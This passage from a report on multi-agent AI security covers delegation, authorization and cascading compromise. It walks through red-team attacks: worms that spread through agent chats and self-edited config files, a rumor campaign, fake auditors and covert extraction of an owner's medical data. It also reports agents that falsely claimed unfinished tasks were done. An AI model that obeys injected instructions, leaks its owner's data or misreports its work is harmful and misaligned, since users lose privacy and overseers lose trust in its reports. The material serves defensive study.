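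Token expiry times also match tasks poorly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can expire in the middle of a job or stay valid after the job is done. Leftover authority is a particular risk with orphaned sub-agents, which keep running after the orchestrator that started them has finished or crashed. An orphaned email-reading agent could still open a hostile message while holding a valid token, and no orchestrator would be waiting for its result.

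Tying authority to the task is safer. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including the end or cancellation of a task, the removal of a tool and the detection of an injection. Revoking an orchestrator's token should also cancel every token derived from it, or the sub-agents will keep their access.

All of this requires a list of existing agents. Employees sometimes set up agents with shared keys or their own accounts and never register them, and a security team cannot revoke access it does not know about. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration rules lead more people to build agents in secret.

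### Tracing authority to a person

Many services receive only the credential of the agent that calls them. A delegation chain adds a signed record of who passed authority to whom, starting with a person. With it, the payment service in the invoice example could detect that the user had granted only read access. If the service checks the record before paying, it can block the payment; otherwise the record only helps investigators afterwards.

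A delegation chain also does not show what prompted a request. It can show that a user gave the finance agent permission to pay, but not that a hostile email prompted the payment to this supplier. Surapani and colleagues therefore want services to check a record of where content came from as well as the delegation chain. Multi-CaMeL's tracking of data between agents is one way to produce this record.

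Chains are harder to maintain across companies. A supplier's server may trust a customer's agent platform without knowing which employee is behind a request, and it may learn too late that the customer has revoked that employee's access. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organization that runs every agent in a system can change any of them, but loses that power once its agents work with those of other organizations.

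### Checks at the tool

An attacker who can mislead a model can also mislead it about what it is allowed to do. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal that separate software must approve before the call runs. Training models to resist injection reduces bad proposals but does not replace this check.

A check that runs close to the model has access to the task and the steps so far, but an agent may be able to reach the tool by another path. A check inside the payment service is hard to avoid, but the service may have no information about the task. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points. They find that the large cloud providers' access controls can already restrict which tools an agent calls, but do not record which user's task justifies a call.

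For payments and other serious actions, they also want a person to approve each request. The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the sources that influenced the request, because a bare "Allow this action?" gives the person no basis for a decision. People who get too many requests start to approve them mechanically, which attackers who try to bypass human approval, as Microsoft's testers did, would probably find easy to exploit.

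### What current frameworks lack

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this protection developers get by default. They drew up eight requirements, including attenuation, short-lived credentials, traceable delegation and checks outside the model, and checked three popular agent frameworks and MCP's authorization standard against them. They ran a scripted scenario on LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analyzed MCP's specification.

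The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add the protection themselves. MCP did better because it provides short-lived tokens and restricts each token to one server, but it does not narrow authority from one agent to the next. Many deployments do not meet even the MCP standard. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

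The researchers also built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools, issues a token with narrower permissions at each handoff and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment with an ordinary bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens the researchers tried, and each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

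The gap between 8,100 and 1.5 follows largely from the setup, in which the bearer token allowed everything and the broker's token allowed only the assigned task. The simulation used no language model, so it did not test whether agents can still do useful work with such narrow permissions, or whether an orchestrator would request the right ones. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their results are good evidence that the checks add little overhead and are hard to forge, but weaker evidence about how much damage the checks would prevent in a real company.

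### Misuse within the granted scope

Attenuation cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the user granted. Suppose the user asks the accounts office to pay this month's invoices, so the payments agent properly receives {pay}. If one of the invoices is fake, paying it is still within scope. The token is valid, the chain leads back to a real person, and a check at the tool finds nothing wrong.

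Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that has authority for an action but uses it toward an attacker's goal. They report that the broker blocks this threat, but it can do so only when the action falls outside the grant, because it can only compare the action with the grant.

Narrower permissions leave less room for misuse. Besides limiting payments to known suppliers, the user could cap the amount and allow only one payment per invoice. But people give agents tasks in ordinary language, and "pay what we owe" specifies none of these limits. Common permission systems are also too coarse to express them. A standard permission to send email, for instance, does not restrict who may receive it. Some newer systems derive precise limits from the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues caution that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce limits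 that are too broad.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read a confidential file and send email can leak the file without exceeding either permission. To prevent this, a check has to consider the agent's earlier actions as well as the current call. Surapani and colleagues list restricting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

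## How does one compromised agent affect many?

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one agent to others and grows as it spreads. It can start with an attack, a software fault or a hallucination. An attack that cascades through the agents' normal interactions is called a cascading compromise.

The fraud in the accounts office passes through three agents but results in a single payment. In the false-alert example from Sotiropoulos, the harm grows as it passes between agents. The detection agent issues one mistaken alert, and the defense agents then cause an outage.

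An agent's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach or damage after compromising it. The detection agent may be unable to shut anything down itself, but its blast radius includes every system the defense agents would shut down in response to its alerts. Limiting the detection agent's own privileges would not remove those systems from its blast radius.

An accident can also expose a system to attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case. A small planning flaw makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then hallucinate results, which others accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and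 compromises another agent.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that the company's researchers staged on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without being asked. The agents posted in a public forum, sent private messages, traded goods and exchanged money. They also voted on each other's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. Other guardrails limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts.

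In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game. The message asked the agent to retrieve private data about its owner's wallet, send it back, and forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next target itself. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent. It kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

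For the next attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to upvote and comment on the post. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that had posted the rumor. Other agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The wait between posts did not stop the rumor, since it grew through comments on one post.

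The researchers also registered three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same victims about an invented audit and named the other two as contacts who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, plus a summary of each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that govern its behavior. These agents tried to verify the request, but the attacker controlled everyone they asked.

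In the last attack, the researchers had an agent collect private data without telling it that it was working for an attacker. They told it that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup. It wrote its own friendly questionnaire, so nothing in its messages pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the first agent passed this information on.

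Some agents resisted. One rejected the fake audit because "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Caution may therefore spread through a network as rumors do, but the researchers did not compare agents that had seen the manifesto with similar ones that hadn't, so something else may explain the refusals.

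Microsoft Research presents these tests as case studies, without success rates by model or controlled measurements of defenses, and the worm test involved only six agents. The tests show that such attacks can work on a live network, but not how often they would succeed or whether the newer models resisted better than GPT-4o.

### Agent worms

A worm is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. Two research attacks from 2024 applied the idea to language models. Morris II used self-replicating prompts to spread between email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread hostile prompts among cooperating agents. Morris II could spread only as long as the assistant kept retrieving a poisoned email.

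*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer-lasting worm, first called ClawWorm after its target, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent, and it has more than 40,000 active installations. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to add instructions to the file that sets its own behavior. OpenClaw loads that file at every restart, so the newly infected agent treats the instructions as its owner's and passes them on.

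The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network and counted a trial as a success if the worm saved itself, ran a harmful command after a restart and then passed itself on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The most effective route was a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which succeeded 82% of the time. No agent removed the worm once it had saved itself. In a separate test, it was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 trials.

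Models sometimes weakened the worm by rewording it. When agents copied the instructions as text, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer, and the worm spread an average of three hops out of a possible five. When it spread through the add-on, it averaged 4.8 hops because each victim downloaded the same file.

An attacker may be able to overcome this weakness. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) optimized the worm's text to keep its effect after agents summarize or paraphrase it. The worm made three hops across different agent frameworks without framework-specific changes. Zha and Wang withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes.

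*Agents of Chaos* (2026) is closer in method to Microsoft's study. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory interacting with agents that had email, chat accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, and agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Both studies can reveal failures that nobody planned to test for, while AgentWorm measures how often one carefully designed attack works. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, which resisted nearly every attack in MultiAgentDojo, so their 63% may not apply to agents running on the strongest current models.

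### A simple model of spread

Whether a worm dies out or keeps growing depends on how many new victims each compromised agent produces. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each compromised agent contacts k others, and that each of them accepts the attack with probability p. The average number of new victims per compromised agent is then:

R = kp

If k = 3 and p = 0.5, then R = 1.5. One compromised agent leads on average to 1.5 more, then 2.25, and so on, so the attack can keep growing. There is still about a 24% chance that it dies out because too many early contacts refuse.

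If p falls to 0.3, then R = 0.9, and the attack eventually dies out. The expected number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − R) = 10. A modest drop in p can therefore turn runaway spread into a limited incident, but ten compromised agents may still do serious harm.

Microsoft's relay message told each agent to forward it to only one other, so R could not exceed 1. The message circulated among the six agents instead of multiplying. A version that told each agent to forward it to three others could have spread much faster.

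Zhang and colleagues use the same formula. They assume five contacts per agent and set p to their measured success rates, which gives R = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They also project the spread through 40,000 agents. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every round of contacts, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. The figure of five contacts is a guess, and the researchers expect the real spread to be slower because people may notice strange requests and some owners change the default settings.

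The simple model omits several things that matter in real systems:

- **Repeated contacts.** An agent that refuses once may accept later. In the AgentWorm trials, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. On the other hand, contacting an agent that is already compromised adds no new victim.
- **Shared memory.** A single poisoned entry can reach every agent that reads it, even if the compromised agent contacts no one.
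- **Identical models.** The model treats each agent's decision as independent. Agents that run on the same language model are likely to accept or refuse the same message, so an attack may take nearly all of them or almost none.

### One stubborn agent in a group

An attacker can also sway a group without passing on any instructions. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied agents that discuss a question and revise their answers. One agent never gives up a false answer. "The agent neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions," Abedini said in a September press release about the work, idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026).

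The researchers used the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted mix:

new belief = γs + (1 − γ)[αb + (1 − α)m]

Here s is the agent's original belief, b is its current belief, and m is the average belief of the agents it listens to, weighted by how much it trusts each one. The number γ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its original belief, and α measures how reluctant it is to change its current one. Both range from 0 to 1.

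If the other agents have no attachment to their original beliefs (γ = 0) but remain open to persuasion, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings them all to its view. If they have some attachment, the group reaches a compromise, and the attacker's influence on it depends on its place in the network. For example, one central agent might talk to five others that do not talk to each other, with peers accounting for 60% of an agent's final belief. By the researchers' formulas, an attacker at the center of this network determines about 67% of the group's average belief, while an attacker at the edge determines about 26%.

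Experiments with six language models produced the same ranking. Groups of six agents spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions that the honest agents answered correctly when there was no attacker. An attacker at the center of the network switched 65% of the honest agents' answers from right to wrong, compared with 33% when all the agents could talk to each other and 24% when the attacker was at the edge.

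In an orchestrated system, the orchestrator is at the center, so the accounts office is safer if an attacker controls only the email reader rather than the orchestrator. But a hijacked email reader can still influence the orchestrator. The experiments tested answers to quiz questions, so they do not show how often a stubborn agent could persuade others to take a harmful action.

### Containment that researchers have tested

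Containment limits how far an attack spreads after it compromises one agent. Zhang and colleagues tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls on four of their models. One restricts which commands an agent can run. The other is a sandbox, an isolated environment that the software discards when a session ends, along with any changes the agent made to its files. The table shows how often each stage of the worm succeeded.

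| Control | Worm saved itself | Harmful command ran | Worm passed itself on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When its commands were restricted, an infected agent did no direct harm but still infected others, because it could edit its own settings without running a command. The sandbox stopped the worm by discarding those edits. The sandbox would probably not have stopped Microsoft's relay message, which spread without changing any files.

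The researchers also added warnings to the agents' instructions. The most detailed version, which told agents never to change their own settings at the request of a message or web page, cut the worm's overall success rate only from 65% to 37%. The sandbox works, but few owners seem to use it. None of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub enabled it, though owners who post their settings publicly may not be typical.

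Zha and Wang designed a defense against worms that spread by getting an agent to save hostile text, read it again later, and then take a risky action. Their software labels text from outsiders and prevents this sequence, for example by removing an agent's risky permissions after it reads such text. They proved that no worm can spread through saved files if the software enforces these rules, and report that the defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated. The proof does not cover attacks that spread without saved files.

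A group can also give less weight to unreliable members. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner quiz each agent on ten questions with known answers, then tell the other agents how far to trust it. With Qwen3-235B, this cut the stubborn agent's success rate from 22% to 3%. But when the attacker answered the quiz correctly and lied afterwards, the rate rose to 61%, far worse than with no defense. Continuing to check agents on a random 20% of questions brought it down to 8%. With GPT-5 mini, the same checks left the rate at 35%, above the 19% without any defense. This attacker knew when the quiz took place, which is the worst case for the defender. Many real tasks have no known answers to check against.

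The evidence on rate limits and monitoring is less direct. Limits on actions ended Microsoft's worm, but only after all six agents had disclosed private data, and the researchers did not compare different limits. Paul and Nandy tested a monitor that sharply reduced attacks on an orchestrator, but they did not measure whether it slows a worm.

### Containment that is only recommended

Microsoft Research recommends several further measures but did not test them. One is a hop limit, which caps how many times agents can forward a message. In the example with R = 1.5, a limit of three hops would hold the expected total to about eight agents. The limit could fail if an agent rewrites a request as its own, as the "onboarding buddy" did, because the software may restart the hop count.

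Rate limits reduce how many agents a compromised agent can contact in a given time. If a limit cut k from 3 to 1 in the same example, R would fall to 0.5 and the expected total to two agents. A limit that only slows messages gives people more time to react but may not reduce the final total. Either kind of limit can delay legitimate work.

Quarantine cuts a suspect agent off from other agents and its tools while someone investigates. A circuit breaker does something similar automatically when activity crosses a threshold. In the false-alert example, it could pause the defense agents after they had shut down two services and wait for a person to approve any further shutdowns. An attacker might trigger a circuit breaker on purpose to stop useful work.

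Independent verification lowers p if the attacker does not control the source of the check. The defense agents could examine the network traffic themselves before acting on an alert. Asking other agents is a weaker check, since they may all rely on the same false report or be controlled by the attacker, as Microsoft's three fake auditors were.

Cross-agent logs record which agent sent what to whom. Investigators can use them to trace an attack that looks harmless from any single agent's position and to identify which agents to quarantine. The logs do not stop an attack unless a person or program acts on them in time.

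The joint government guidance, published on May 1, 2026, includes many of these ideas. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating high-risk agents from the rest, limiting agents' use of resources, and recording all exchanges between agents in unified logs that agents cannot alter. The agencies use "quarantine" only for requests to delete logs, which they say should be held until a person reviews them.

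The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they run on the same model or read the same poisoned report. The agencies also suggest trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly, but the quiz experiments show how an attacker can earn a high score and then misuse it.

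The guidance contains no test results for these measures, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. For now, they advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out using them to make payments in the accounts office.
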